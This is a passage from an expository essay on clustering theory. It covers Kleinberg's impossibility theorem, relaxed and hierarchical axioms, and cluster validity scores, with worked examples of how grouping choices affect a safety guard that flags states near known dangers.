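A similar argument covers the opposite case. Suppose the rule leaves every state on its own for some set of distances. We can scale those distances down until they are all smaller than the distances in d₂, then increase them to match d₂. Because every state is its own group, every distance is between groups, and increasing them doesn't change the grouping. The rule therefore always leaves every state on its own.

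The first version of the argument only reduces distances within a group, and the second only increases distances between groups. Each uses half of the consistency property, so the impossibility still holds if a designer requires only one half. Kłopotek and Kłopotek credit Margareta Ackerman and colleagues with proving both of these stronger results earlier.

Kleinberg's own proof is longer but explains more about what goes wrong. The online exposition *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* goes through the steps. The proof's main tool is a pair of numbers a and b, with a smaller than b, such that the rule has to return a particular partition whenever all distances within its groups are at most a and all distances between them are at least b.

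Consistency guarantees that such a pair exists for every partition that the rule ever returns. Take some distances that produced the partition. Let a be the smallest distance within a group and b the largest distance between groups, and lower a if it is not already below b. Any other distances that meet the two conditions can be reached by reducing distances within groups and increasing those between them, so the answer stays the same. (If a partition has no distances of one kind, the corresponding number can be anything.)

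Suppose a rule for three states P, Q and R groups P with Q and leaves R separate when the distances are PQ = 2, PR = 5 and QR = 6, but separates all three when the distances are 3, 4 and 5. By consistency, it must group P with Q and leave R separate whenever PQ is at most 2 and the other two distances are at least 6. It must also separate all three states whenever every distance is at least 5.

If PQ is 2 and the other two distances are 6, the rule pairs P with Q. Multiplying every distance by 2.5 gives 5, 15 and 15. Every distance is now at least 5, so the rule has to separate all three. But scale-invariance requires the same partition before and after the multiplication, so no scale-invariant and consistent rule can return both partitions.

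The general case works in the same way. One partition refines another if it results from splitting some of the other's groups. Suppose a rule can return both a coarse partition, forced by a′ and b′, and a finer one that refines it, forced by a and b. Give the states these distances:

| Pair of states | Distance | Distance after multiplying by b/a′ |
|---|---|---|
| In the same small group | a·a′/b | a |
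| In the same large group but different small groups | a′ | b |
| In different large groups | b′ | more than b |

The middle column forces the coarse partition, because no distance within a large group exceeds a′ and all distances between large groups equal b′. The right-hand column forces the fine partition. But the two columns differ only in scale, so a scale-invariant rule must give the same partition for both. The distances obey the triangle inequality, so requiring a true metric doesn't remove the contradiction.

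It follows that if a rule is scale-invariant and consistent, the partitions it can return form an antichain, meaning that none of them refines another. Richness requires that the rule be able to return every partition, including ones that refine others, so no rule can satisfy all three conditions.

The antichain result shows the practical limits better than the theorem does. Suppose a cleaning robot's log contains wet floor, ice and dry floor. If a scale-invariant, consistent rule can ever group wet floor with ice and leave dry floor apart, it can never separate all three, however different ice turns out to be. The problem therefore extends beyond the extreme cases of one big group or all single states.

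Kleinberg also proved the converse, that any antichain is the full range of some scale-invariant and consistent rule. One such rule adds up the distances within groups for each partition in the antichain and picks the partition with the smallest total. The rule has to choose from a restricted list because otherwise it would always put each state in its own group, which makes the total zero.

### Any two properties are possible

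Single linkage in effect links the closest pairs of states first, and it needs a rule for when to stop. All states connected by links form a group. Kleinberg showed that under each of three different stopping rules, single linkage violates a different one of the theorem's three properties and satisfies the other two.

In one example, four states lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 feet along a line. The state at 3 feet is a known danger, and the mechanism flags every state that shares a group with a known danger.

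| When single linkage stops | Groups | Flagged | Property given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| At k = 2 groups | {0, 1, 3} and {7} | 0, 1 and 3 | Richness |
| After linking all pairs within r = 1.5 | {0, 1}, {3} and {7} | 3 | Scale-invariance |
| After linking all pairs within α = 0.6 of the largest distance | {0, 1, 3, 7} | All four | Consistency |

In the last row, the largest distance is 7, so the rule links all pairs up to 4.2 apart. The gaps between neighbours are 1, 2 and 4, so everything joins into one group. The number of flagged states ranges from one to four, although the distances and the linking method are the same throughout.

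Stopping at k groups is scale-invariant because multiplying all the distances by the same positive number doesn't change their order. It is consistent, provided ties are broken in a fixed way, because the links within groups are at most as long as any distance between groups, and the permitted changes never lengthen distances within groups or shorten distances between them. But with k = 2, only seven of the 15 partitions of the four states are possible. Even if the states were unrelated kinds of situation, some would have to share a group.

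The distance-r rule is rich, because a designer can get any partition by placing states within r of each other exactly when they belong together. It is consistent, because links of length r or less stay within r and gaps longer than r stay longer than r. It is not scale-invariant. If an engineer converts the log to metres, the states lie at 0, 0.30, 0.91 and 2.13. The largest gap is now 1.22, so a rule that still uses r = 1.5 joins all four states and flags them all.

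Converting the threshold along with the log would have prevented this. In a system with well-documented units, giving up scale-invariance does little harm, and with a bisimulation distance it is probably the right choice. It does more harm when distances have no natural unit. If a team replaces the neural network that computes its embeddings, the new network may put different distances between the same inputs, and nobody can look up a conversion factor for the old threshold.

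The fraction-α rule adjusts its threshold automatically, so it is scale-invariant. It is also rich for three or more states. To get several groups, a designer can set all distances within groups to 1 and all distances between groups to the same number above 1/α. To get a single group, the distances need to be unequal, as in the four-state example.

With only two states, this rule never links them, because the only distance is also the largest. Kłopotek and Kłopotek point out that for two states, scale-invariance and richness conflict even without consistency. There is just one distance, and multiplying it by a suitable number turns it into any other, so a scale-invariant rule gives the same answer whatever that distance is and cannot satisfy richness.

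The fraction-α rule breaks consistency if the state at 0 moves to 2 and the state at 1 moves to 2.5. All four states were in one group, and no distance between them has increased, so a consistent rule would keep them together. But the largest distance is now 5, which lowers the threshold to 3. The gap of 4 between the states at 3 and 7 is now too long to link, so the state at 7 loses its flag even though its distance from the known danger hasn't changed.

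Consistency can fail in the other direction too. With α = 0.25 and the original positions, the threshold is 1.75, and only the states at 0 and 1 share a group. If a faulty sensor then records the state at 7 as being at 12, the only distances that change are between groups, and they all increase. The threshold rises to 3, which links the states at 1 and 3, so the states at 0 and 1 join the dangerous group even though their distances from the danger have not changed.

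The false reading clearly supports consistency, but the case with α = 0.6 is less clear. Three of the states had moved close together and the fourth had not, so splitting them was reasonable. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, call consistency arguably the most contentious of the three properties because a change that is supposed to confirm a group can also create distinct subgroups inside it, which a consistent rule has to ignore. A hierarchy of nested groups can record both the group and its subgroups.

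### Why k-means and k-median fail

Two standard clustering methods, k-means and k-median, fail two of Kleinberg's three conditions, although a method only has to fail one. Both divide the states into a fixed number of groups, so neither satisfies richness, and Kleinberg proved that neither satisfies consistency. Single linkage fails only richness when it is stopped at k groups.

The k-median method chooses k of the states as centres so that the total distance from the states to their nearest centres is as small as possible, then groups the states by nearest centre. Kleinberg's proof covers a family of such methods, including a squared-distance version that stands in for k-means. The proof starts with one large loose group and one small tight group, then divides the large group into two halves and tightens each.

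Suppose a car's log holds 100 records of routine driving, each 10 away from every other routine record, and 10 records of near-collisions, each 1 away from the other nine. Every routine record is 11 away from every near-collision. With k = 2, placing one centre in each set gives the smallest total distance, 99 × 10 + 9 × 1 = 999. Placing both centres among the routine records would give 98 × 10 + 10 × 11 = 1,090. The method therefore separates routine driving from near-collisions.

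Now suppose the routine records split into two halves, city driving and motorway driving, with a distance of 1 within each half and still 10 between the halves. Every distance that changed was within a group and got smaller.

| Centres | Total before | Total after | Squared total before | Squared total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One routine, one near-collision | 999 | 558 | 9,909 | 5,058 |
| One in each half of the routine records | 1,090 | 208 | 11,010 | 1,308 |

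After the change, the clustering objective is lower when both centres are used for routine driving. The near-collisions are equally far from the two centres and must be grouped with either city or motorway driving. If they all join city driving and one dangerous member makes the whole group dangerous, the mechanism flags 50 harmless records. If the group takes the majority label instead, the mechanism misses all ten near-collisions. Setting k to 3 would have solved the problem, but nothing in the original distances suggested that a third group would be needed.

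This example is artificial because a hundred states that are all equally far apart need a space of at least 99 dimensions, and k-means usually works with far fewer. The centres in k-means are also averages, which need not be states in the log. Kłopotek and Kłopotek object that Kleinberg's framework allows distances that cannot occur in ordinary space, but they find that k-means violates consistency in ordinary space too.

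Two dimensions are enough for an example. Suppose one state lies at the centre of a circle of radius 1 and 40 others lie on the circle. Twenty are close together on the right, and their average is about 0.95 from the central state. The other 20 are on the left in two bunches of ten, one near the top and one near the bottom. Their average falls between the two bunches, only about 0.74 from the central state. With k = 2, k-means groups the central state with the left-hand states because their average is closer.

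The two left-hand bunches then slide along the circle towards each other until their average is 0.97 from the central state. The left-hand states are closer to one another and farther from those on the right, and each is still exactly 1 from the central state. A consistent rule would keep the same groups, but k-means moves the central state to the right-hand group because that group's average is now nearer. K-means compares states with averages, and an average can move away from a state even when no member of the group does. This cannot happen on a line, and k-means is consistent there.

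Kłopotek and Kłopotek find it counterintuitive that a method as widely used as k-means lacks two of the three properties, and they see this as a fault in the properties. That is a reasonable view, since a definition of good clustering that excludes k-means may be a poor definition. But the circle example shows a real weakness for a safety mechanism, whatever one thinks of the axioms. If the left-hand group is the dangerous one, the central state loses its flag even though it has not moved farther from any dangerous state.

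### How far the theorem reaches

Kleinberg's theorem takes the distances as given, so it applies to an ideal distance as much as to a careless one. A designer who had worked out the exact bisimulation distance between every pair of states would still have to give up one of the three properties when grouping them. The theorem does not show that the choice of distance is arbitrary, which has to be argued separately.

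All three properties describe how a rule behaves across many possible sets of distances. Someone who groups a log once, checks the groups by hand and never recomputes them has only one set of distances, so scale-invariance and consistency don't apply. These two properties matter when a mechanism regroups the same states after an engineer recalibrates a sensor or retrains a network. They don't cover new states, because the theorem compares different distances on a fixed set of states. Even a rule with all three properties, if one existed, could regroup old states when a harmless new one arrived, as single linkage did with the robot's log.

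The theorem also depends on Kleinberg's requirement that a clustering function return a partition for every set of distances. Such a function cannot report that the states form no sensible groups. In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David argue that the impossibility is largely "an artifact of the specific formalism" rather than an inherent feature of clustering. They propose restating the principles as requirements on measures of clustering quality, instead of on clustering functions.

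The theorem doesn't cover rules that compute no partition, such as a fixed radius, and these can behave differently. In the four-state example, a radius of 2 around the danger at 3 flags the state at 1 but not the state at 0. Single linkage with r = 2 flags both, because 0 is close to 1 and 1 is close to 3. In a partition, two states that each belong with a third must also belong with each other, but two states that are each close to a third need not be close to each other. A fixed radius is still sensitive to changes of unit. With the log in metres, a radius of 2 reaches all four states.

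The theorem also doesn't predict that any particular guard will fail. Whether a guard makes mistakes depends on which states are dangerous, and a clustering function isn't given that information. If 3 is the only dangerous state of the four, the rule with r = 1.5 makes no errors, even though it is not scale-invariant. If 1 is dangerous too, that rule misses it, while the rule that stops at two groups catches both but raises a false alarm at 0. If the dangerous states are 3 and 7, only the fraction-α rule catches both, with false alarms at 0 and 1.

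## Can changed axioms or nested groupings avoid the impossibility?

Kleinberg's contradiction disappears if a designer weakens the requirements, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this. They mostly criticise consistency, the requirement that a rule keep the same groups when distances within groups shrink and those between groups grow. The most recent proposal keeps close versions of all three properties but replaces the single partition with a hierarchy of nested groups. It does not settle which of these groups a guard should act on.

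### Does consistency ask too much?

Consistency puts no limit on how unevenly the distances change. In the car's log, the routine records drew together into two clusters, city and motorway driving, and a consistent rule would have had to ignore the split. Distances between groups can also grow unevenly. Ackerman and Ben-David show a data set with six good groups and a permitted change after which three groups describe it better. For example, suppose six kinds of fault all lie 5 apart, and a new sensor changes the distances so that the faults form three pairs, 5 apart within each pair and 100 apart between pairs. No two groups have moved closer together, but most people would now see three groups.

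Ackerman and Ben-David accept that strengthening a grouping shouldn't make it worse. But Kleinberg's consistency axiom also requires that no other grouping become better than it, and they attribute the impossibility to this extra requirement. They add that axioms for clustering should hold for every method that people recognise as clustering, whereas each of Kleinberg's three fails for some natural method.

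A defender of consistency could reply that it is only meant to keep a rule's grouping unchanged when the evidence for that grouping gets stronger, not to pick out the most natural groups. A team that has checked its groups of dangerous states by hand has good reason to want this, since otherwise a better sensor could force them to redo that work. But the guard then can't respond when one kind of accident turns out to be two.

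### Weaker requirements on a single partition

Kleinberg also tried weakening consistency, as Kłopotek (2024) recounts in *Wide Gaps and Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms for k-Means*. In the weaker version, the groups may change as long as one partition refines the other. That still conflicts with full richness, but the conflict disappears if the rule need not be able to produce the partition that puts every state in its own group. Single linkage then satisfies the axioms if it links all pairs within a fixed multiple of the smallest distance in the log. This stopping rule looks sensitive to measurement, because if a robot logs almost the same state twice, the smallest distance drops to nearly zero and most other groups split up.

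Ackerman and Ben-David restate the axioms for scores of clustering quality. Their version of consistency requires only that strengthening a partition never worsen its score. Richness requires that every partition, except the two trivial ones (a single group, or every state on its own), have the best score for some set of distances. They also require that the score not depend on which particular states are involved.

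The relative margin is one score that meets all these requirements. It uses one representative state from each group and divides every other state's distance to the nearest representative by its distance to the second nearest. The score is the average of these ratios for the choice of representatives that makes the average lowest. A lower score means a better grouping. The table gives the scores for the car's log before and after routine driving split into city and motorway driving.

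| Partition | Score before the split | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Routine driving; near-collisions | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| City driving; motorway driving; near-collisions | 0.92 | 0.10 |

The score of the old partition improves, as the new axiom requires, but the three-way partition overtakes it.

The impossibility applies again if a guard always adopts the best-scoring partition, because that procedure is itself a clustering function. It is scale-invariant and can return every non-trivial partition. With four or more states, some of these partitions refine others, so by Kleinberg's antichain result the procedure can't be consistent. Kłopotek similarly objects that axioms for scores place no requirements on the clustering function itself.

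In *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering*, Zadeh and Ben-David (2012) keep Kleinberg's consistency but have the user supply the number of groups, k. Richness then covers only partitions into k groups. None of these refines another, so the antichain result no longer causes a contradiction. In this setting, single linkage and min-sum clustering both have all three properties. Min-sum clustering chooses the k groups with the smallest total distance between members of the same group.

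These two methods can still treat dangers very differently. With k = 2, single linkage separates the near-collisions from routine driving in the car's original log, while min-sum clustering puts all ten near-collisions in a group with 44 or 45 routine records. Separating the two kinds gives a total of 49,545, because the group of 100 routine records contains so many pairs, whereas the mixed grouping gives 29,745. A method can therefore meet the relaxed axioms and still group dangerous states with harmless ones.

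Zadeh and Ben-David then add two conditions, and single linkage is the only method that meets both along with consistency and the new richness condition. The first is that the groups depend only on the order of the distances, not their sizes. The second is that they depend only on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the states. They recommend single linkage when items descend from one another through small changes, as DNA sequences and copied folk tales do. Attack prompts that people edit and repost may descend from one another in the same way. But a series of small edits can also turn an attack into a harmless request, and single linkage would put the two in the same group. *Classifying Clustering Schemes* (Carlsson and Mémoli, 2010) describes the method as notorious for this "chaining effect", which occurs because the method ignores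 how densely the states are packed.

Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, let the number of groups change. Their procedure finds the lowest value of the clustering objective for each number of groups and chooses the number at which this value falls by the largest factor. After the split in the car's log, the lowest values of the squared-distance objective for one, two, three and four groups are 6,259, 1,308, 107 and 106, so the procedure chooses three. They require consistency only if the chosen number stays the same.

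Single linkage always satisfies this refined version. Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that k-means does too if the groups are well separated and similar in size. Each state must be more than 5.3 times as far from any other group's centre as from its own, and no group may have more than 1.5 times as many members as another. The three groups in the car's log are far enough apart, but their sizes differ too much, since one has 50 members and another has 10. Dangerous events are usually much rarer than ordinary ones, so the guarantee will often not apply to safety data. Kłopotek also objects that the refined axiom is little help in constructing tests with known answers, because it is usually impossible to tell in advance whether the best number of groups will change.

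### The problem with k-means in a fixed space

K-means averages coordinates, so every state needs a position in a space with a fixed number of dimensions. Consistency lets distances change independently, and the new distances may not correspond to any positions. Suppose P, Q and R lie at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, and P and Q share a group. Consistency allows PQ to shrink to 0.5 while PR stays at 5 and QR at 4, but no three points can have these distances because they violate the triangle inequality.

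Kłopotek raises this problem and argues that the axiom should apply only to data that really fall into groups. K-means also violated consistency when bunches of states slid around a circle, so impossible distances don't fully explain the failure. A wide enough gap between groups prevents both problems. Let Q be the total that k-means minimises. If every distance between groups is greater than √(2Q), those groups give the lowest total, and they still do after any change that consistency allows. For changes that lead outside ordinary space, Kłopotek calculates the total from the distances between states instead of from averages.

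In one of Kłopotek's examples, six points lie between 1.1 and 1.6 on a line and six between 3.1 and 3.6. Q is 0.35, so the guarantee requires a gap of more than 0.84, and the actual gap is 1.5. However, Q grows with the number of records. With 100 times as many records in practically the same places, Q would be about 35 and the gap would have to be more than 8.4. A growing log can therefore lose the guarantee even if its groups look the same.

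### From one partition to nested groups

A hierarchy can show routine driving both as one group and as two. In *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, Carlsson and Mémoli (2010) used this to prove a uniqueness theorem where Kleinberg had found an impossibility. Single linkage is the only method that meets their conditions.

Their hierarchies record the distance at which states merge. Two states on their own must merge at the distance between them, and in a larger set no states may merge below the smallest distance between any two of them. The most demanding condition is functoriality. If a map from one set of states into another increases no distance, it must not increase the distance at which any two states merge.

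Adding a record to a log is a map of this kind, since the old distances stay the same. A designer who accepts functoriality must therefore accept that new records can make old states merge at a smaller distance, but never at a larger one. In the robot's log, adding the harmless state Y lowers the distance at which single linkage merges X and S from 1.80 to 1.12.

How far the theorem answers Kleinberg is debatable. Arias-Castro and Coda (2024), in *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering*, find the connection unclear because the two sets of axioms don't match very closely. Carlsson and Mémoli observed in *Persistent Clustering and a Theorem of J. Kleinberg* (2008) that single linkage has analogues of Kleinberg's three properties, but they proved their uniqueness result from different conditions.

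### Hierarchical versions of Kleinberg's axioms

Kuroda and colleagues stayed closer to the original axioms in their September 2026 paper. Their hierarchies record which groups exist but not the distances at which they merge. Every hierarchy contains the whole set and each single state, and any two groups are either nested or have no members in common. A method qualifies if it meets four conditions:

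- Scale-invariance: rescaling all the distances leaves the hierarchy unchanged.
- Partition richness: for every partition, some set of distances gives a hierarchy that contains all its groups.
- Partition consistency: if a hierarchy contains all the groups of a partition, it still contains them after distances within those groups shrink and distances between them grow.
- Permutation invariance: the order in which the log lists the states makes no difference.

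These conditions are compatible because a hierarchy can contain many partitions at once, including both the coarse partition and the finer one that Kleinberg's proof derives from distances differing only in scale. Richness is also a weaker condition here, since a partition only has to appear somewhere in the hierarchy.

One qualifying method accepts a group if every distance inside it is smaller than every distance from a member to an outsider. Rescaling doesn't affect these comparisons, and the changes that consistency allows only make the condition easier to meet. To obtain any given partition, a designer can set distances within its groups to 1 and distances between them to 2.

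The accepted groups are also properly nested. Suppose two of them partly overlapped, with x in both, y only in the first and z only in the second. The first group would require x to be closer to y than to z, and the second would require the opposite.

A designer can make this method stricter by choosing a margin, η, above 0 and at most 1. The largest distance inside a group, divided by the smallest distance from a member to an outsider, must be less than η. Each value of η gives a different qualifying method, so there are uncountably many. A margin below 1 also guards against noise. If all pairs are at distance 1 except one pair that is closer by a ten-billionth, a margin of 1 makes that pair a group, but a margin of 0.9 doesn't.

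Single linkage also qualifies if it merges all tied groups at once. The usual version merges two groups at a time, so when three states are equally far apart, an arbitrary detail such as their order in the log decides which two merge first.

Several other standard methods fail partition consistency. Complete linkage, for example, measures the distance between two groups by their farthest members. Suppose A, B and C are records of icy floor and H is a record of dry floor, with these distances:

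| AB | AC | BC | CH | AH | BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

Complete linkage merges B with C and then adds A, so the icy records form a group. If the distance between A and B shrinks to 3, the method merges A with B first. C is now 5 from H but 6 from the farther member of the new pair, so C merges with H. The icy records no longer form a group, and C is grouped with the dry floor, even though none of C's distances changed. Kuroda and colleagues show that average linkage and Ward's method, which merges the groups whose union adds least to the total squared spread, fail in similar examples.

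### Where do the qualifying methods agree?

Two qualifying methods can return groups that don't fit into one hierarchy. Suppose K and L are known dangers 1 apart. M is 3 from K and 10 from L, while N is 4 from each of them and 10 from M. Single linkage groups K, L and M, because M is closer to K than N is to either K or L. A method David Bryant and Vincent Berry proposed in 2001 uses averages and groups K, L and N instead. If a guard flags every state in the group of three, the choice of method decides whether it flags M or N.

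Kuroda and colleagues construct uncountably many qualifying methods, any two of which conflict in this way for some distances. So there is no finest method, meaning a qualifying method that always includes every group the others find.

They also prove that every qualifying method includes all groups that are sufficiently well separated. The margin η that guarantees inclusion depends on the method, but one always exists. The proof uses the same kind of numbers a and b as Kleinberg's. By richness, some distances make the method return both a group C and the group of everything outside C. Let a be the smallest distance inside C and b the largest distance between a member of C and a non-member.

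Any other distances that give C a separation ratio below a/b can be rescaled so that every distance inside C is below a and every distance from C to an outsider is above b. C is then tighter and farther from everything else than it was under the distances that produced it, so consistency keeps it in the hierarchy. (Distances among the outsiders require an extra step.) By scale-invariance, C is also in the hierarchy for the distances before rescaling.

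Any finite collection of qualifying methods therefore shares a core of well-separated groups, since a designer can use the smallest of their margins. But the only groups that all qualifying methods share are the whole set and the single states, because a strict enough margin excludes any other group, however well separated it is.

An extra condition gives a core of groups that doesn't depend on which methods are compared. Some sets of distances already describe a hierarchy, because the two largest distances among any three states are equal. The condition requires a method to return exactly that hierarchy in such cases. With this condition added, a method always includes every group that passes with a margin of 1. Single linkage and the Bryant–Berry method both meet the condition.

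Kuroda and colleagues measured this core on four standard data sets. Excluding single states and the whole set, the core contained between 19 and 29 per cent of the groups in the single-linkage hierarchy. For images of handwritten digits, it contained 426 of 1,795 groups. These counts include groups of only two or three states, so they don't show whether the methods agree about the large groups that a guard might use to define a type of danger.

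### What can a guard do with a hierarchy?

The choice between qualifying methods matters less when a group of dangerous states is well separated. If icy records lie within 1 of each other and at least 20 from everything else, the ratio of these distances is at most 0.05, and any method with a margin above 0.05 will keep them together. This guarantee does not cover states near the edge of a group, such as M and N.

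Even when the methods agree, a guard that needs one partition must choose a level of the hierarchy, and Kuroda and colleagues point out that Kleinberg's theorem applies to every rule for choosing one. They leave procedures that use the whole hierarchy to future work. One possibility is to give an unlabelled state the label found in the smallest group that contains both it and a labelled state. In the robot's log, measured in metres and metres per second, single linkage then repeats its earlier miss, because X gets its label from S. With the separation method and a margin of 1, the smallest such group is the whole log, which contains both a safe and a dangerous label, so the designer would need a separate rule for that case.

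All these results also assume that the distances are already fixed. Kuroda and colleagues show that raising every distance to the same positive power preserves their axioms, but other common ways of preparing the data may not. Principal component analysis, which shortens each list of numbers by keeping the directions in which the data vary most, can break both richness and consistency.

Changing only the units can alter the core. The table shows which groups in the robot's log pass with a margin of 1. D and X are dangerous, and S and Y are safe.

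| Unit of edge distance | Unit of speed | Groups in the core, with separation ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Metres | Metres per second | {X, Y}: 0.89 |
| Decimetres | Metres per second | {X, Y}: 0.10; {S, X, Y}: 0.67 |
| Metres | Decimetres per second | {D, X}: 0.15; {S, Y}: 0.51 |

Only the last choice of units separates the dangerous states from the safe ones. With the edge distance in decimetres, X and Y form a better-separated group than either correct group, although the robot can stop in Y but not in X. Single linkage and the Bryant–Berry method would both include this pair, so a designer who compared them would find that they agree on a grouping that hides the danger in X.

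## Can validity scores or stability tests find the right grouping?

The axioms rule out some clustering methods but don't determine which grouping a guard should use or how many groups it should have. Engineers usually try several numbers of groups and keep the result with the best validity score, which rates how compact and well separated the groups are. Others keep the grouping that changes least when they repeat the clustering on slightly different data. Both procedures are easy to run because they use no information about which states are dangerous, but for the same reason a grouping can do well on both and still put dangerous states among harmless ones.

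### How the scores work

Peter Rousseeuw introduced the silhouette, probably the best-known validity score, in 1987. For each state i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its own group. Then take its average distance to the members of each other group, and let b(i) be the smallest of these averages. The silhouette of the state is

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

A state that is alone in its group gets 0. The silhouette of the whole grouping is the average of s(i) over all states and lies between −1 and 1. A negative s(i) means the state is closer, on average, to another group than to its own.

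The four states at 0, 1, 3 and 7 feet, with a known danger at 3, are few enough to work through by hand. The table compares two ways of dividing them into two groups.

| State | a and b in {0, 1, 3}, {7} | s | a and b in {0, 1}, {3, 7} | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 7 | 0.71 | 1 and 5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.5 and 6 | 0.75 | 1 and 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.5 and 4 | 0.38 | 4 and 2.5 | −0.38 |
| 7 | alone | 0 | 4 and 6.5 | 0.38 |
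| Average | | 0.46 | | 0.39 |

The first grouping has the highest score of any division into two or three groups. Using this grouping, a guard that flags every state in the same group as a known danger would flag 0 and 1 but not 7.

Other scores measure compactness and separation differently. The Calinski–Harabasz index uses squared distances. Its numerator measures how far the averages of the groups lie from the average of all the data, and its denominator measures how far the states lie from the average of their own group. With n states in k groups, it is

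CH = [(between-group sum of squares) / (k − 1)] / [(within-group sum of squares) / (n − k)]

Higher is better. For a fixed number of groups, the grouping with the highest index is the one that k-means looks for.

For each pair of groups, the Davies–Bouldin index adds the two groups' spreads (the average distance from a member to the group's centre) and divides by the distance between the centres. The index is the average of each group's highest ratio, so lower is better. A group with one member has a spread of zero and therefore looks perfectly compact, but Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena (2022), in *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?*, set its spread to infinity, which rules such groups out.

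With that convention, the three scores select three different groupings of the same four states, and the guard flags different states each time.

| Score | Best division into two or three groups | Flagged along with 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | {0, 1, 3}, {7} | 0 and 1 |
| Calinski–Harabasz | {0, 1}, {3}, {7} | nothing |
| Davies–Bouldin | {0, 1}, {3, 7} | 7 |

If the spread of a single state counts as zero instead, the Davies–Bouldin index agrees with Calinski–Harabasz, and 7 is no longer flagged. Four states are too few for any of these scores to be reliable, but they also disagree on large data sets.

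All three scores require at least two groups, so they can't show that the data form only one. The gap statistic, which Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie proposed in 2001, can detect a single group. It uses the within-group sum of squares, which falls as the number of groups rises even when the data have no structure. For example, if states are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in half reduces the sum to a quarter. The statistic therefore measures how far the logarithm of the sum falls below its average for random data covering the same range. Roughly speaking, the method selects the smallest number of groups at which adding another would not increase this gap.

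The informal alternative is to plot the sum of squares against the number of groups and look for an "elbow", where the curve suddenly flattens. With learned embeddings, the curve may not have one. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) plots the curve for five ways of embedding documents about 363 US urban areas and finds only a gradual bend each time. It chooses five groups as a reasonable trade-off and explains that a gradual bend is expected if the documents are spread out rather than concentrated around a few points.

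### Why a score cannot choose between two scales

Converting the four positions from feet to metres doesn't affect the silhouette, because a and b shrink by the same factor, but other recodings do. An engineer who thinks ratios matter more than differences might replace each number x with log₂(1 + x), which turns 0, 1, 3 and 7 into 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Grouping of the original states | Silhouette on the raw scale | Silhouette on the log scale | Flagged along with 3 |
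|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 3}, {7} | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0 and 1 |
| {0, 1}, {3, 7} | 0.39 | 0.47 | 7 |

The order has reversed, and so have the guard's decisions about all three unlabelled states. Each score in the table is computed from one scale's distances, so it can't show whether those distances are the right ones. The highest score, 0.47, shows that the groups on the log scale are tidy if log distances are right, but it isn't a reason to adopt that scale.

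Comparing silhouette scores across scales can make any grouping look perfect, provided every group has at least two members. For example, if somebody recodes 0 and 3 as one number and 1 and 7 as another, every a (a point's average distance to the rest of its group) becomes zero, so the odd grouping {0, 3}, {1, 7} has a perfect silhouette of 1.

Neural networks can do this by accident, since training can pull inputs into tight bunches whether or not the bunches are meaningful. *Deep Clustering Evaluation* (2024) warns that comparing scores across embedding spaces may fail for this reason, and that even two training runs of the same algorithm can produce different spaces. *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) gives an example. It runs k-means on embeddings of six known kinds of document, produced by several neural networks, and sets the number of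 groups to six. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well the result matches the known kinds, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated grouping.

| Network that computed the embedding | Match with the known kinds (ARI) | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| ColPali | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Donut | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Gemma3 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| InternVL3 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Among these four networks, the silhouette score rises as the match gets worse. Someone choosing the embedding with the highest silhouette score would have picked InternVL3 and rejected the only one that sorted every document correctly.

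### Do high scores match known groups?

A fairer test keeps the distances fixed and checks whether the scores identify good groupings. Two large benchmarks have done this in different ways, and their results differ on how well the silhouette performs.

Gagolewski and colleagues studied the groupings that result from maximising a validity score. They tested 52 scores, many of them variants of one another, on 62 data sets for which experts had supplied at least one reference grouping, and always used the experts' number of groups. For each data set, they collected about 100 starting groupings from existing clustering methods, random guesses and the experts' labels. A search program then moved one data point at a time between groups to raise the score, and stopped after 250 steps without improvement.

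The starting points included the experts' labels. If the search ends at a different grouping, that grouping scores higher than the experts' one, so the difference isn't due to the search missing the experts' grouping.

Most of the scores led to groupings that matched the experts' labels poorly. Gagolewski and colleagues say that several are particularly poor targets for optimisation, including Davies–Bouldin, the silhouette and the versions of the Dunn index that don't use nearest neighbours. The groupings that maximised Davies–Bouldin typically had one huge group and a few tiny ones. Their median inequality in group size was 0.95, compared with 0.13 for Calinski–Harabasz, on a scale where 0 means that all groups are the same size and values near 1 mean that one group has nearly everything. Scores based on each point's nearest neighbours did better, but these were largely the team's own proposals,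 and many of the data sets are drawings of rings, spirals and similar shapes, which suit such scores.

The failure on the sonar data set matters for safety because the echoes come either from rocks or from a metal cylinder that stands in for a mine. No method in the study produced a grouping with an ARI above 0.036. Classifiers trained on the labels do much better, so the echoes contain information that separates mines from rocks. But the two don't form separate clumps under Euclidean distance, and a validity score can't find a group of dangers that doesn't form one in the chosen space.

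Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025), in *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, tested how well 26 scores rank the groupings that real methods produce. They generated 16,177 artificial data sets with known groups, ran eight clustering algorithms on them, and checked whether each score put the results in the same order as measures that use the correct answer. (They left out the gap statistic because it cannot rank an arbitrary collection of groupings.)

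When the number of groups varied, the silhouette and Calinski–Harabasz were among the six scores that stood out. Results were less favourable when all the candidate groupings had the same number of groups. The table gives the average rank correlation with the reference order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Score | All data | Up to 25 dimensions | More than 25 dimensions | Overlapping groups |
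|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calinski–Harabasz | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Silhouette | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Davies–Bouldin | 0.24 | 0.39 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

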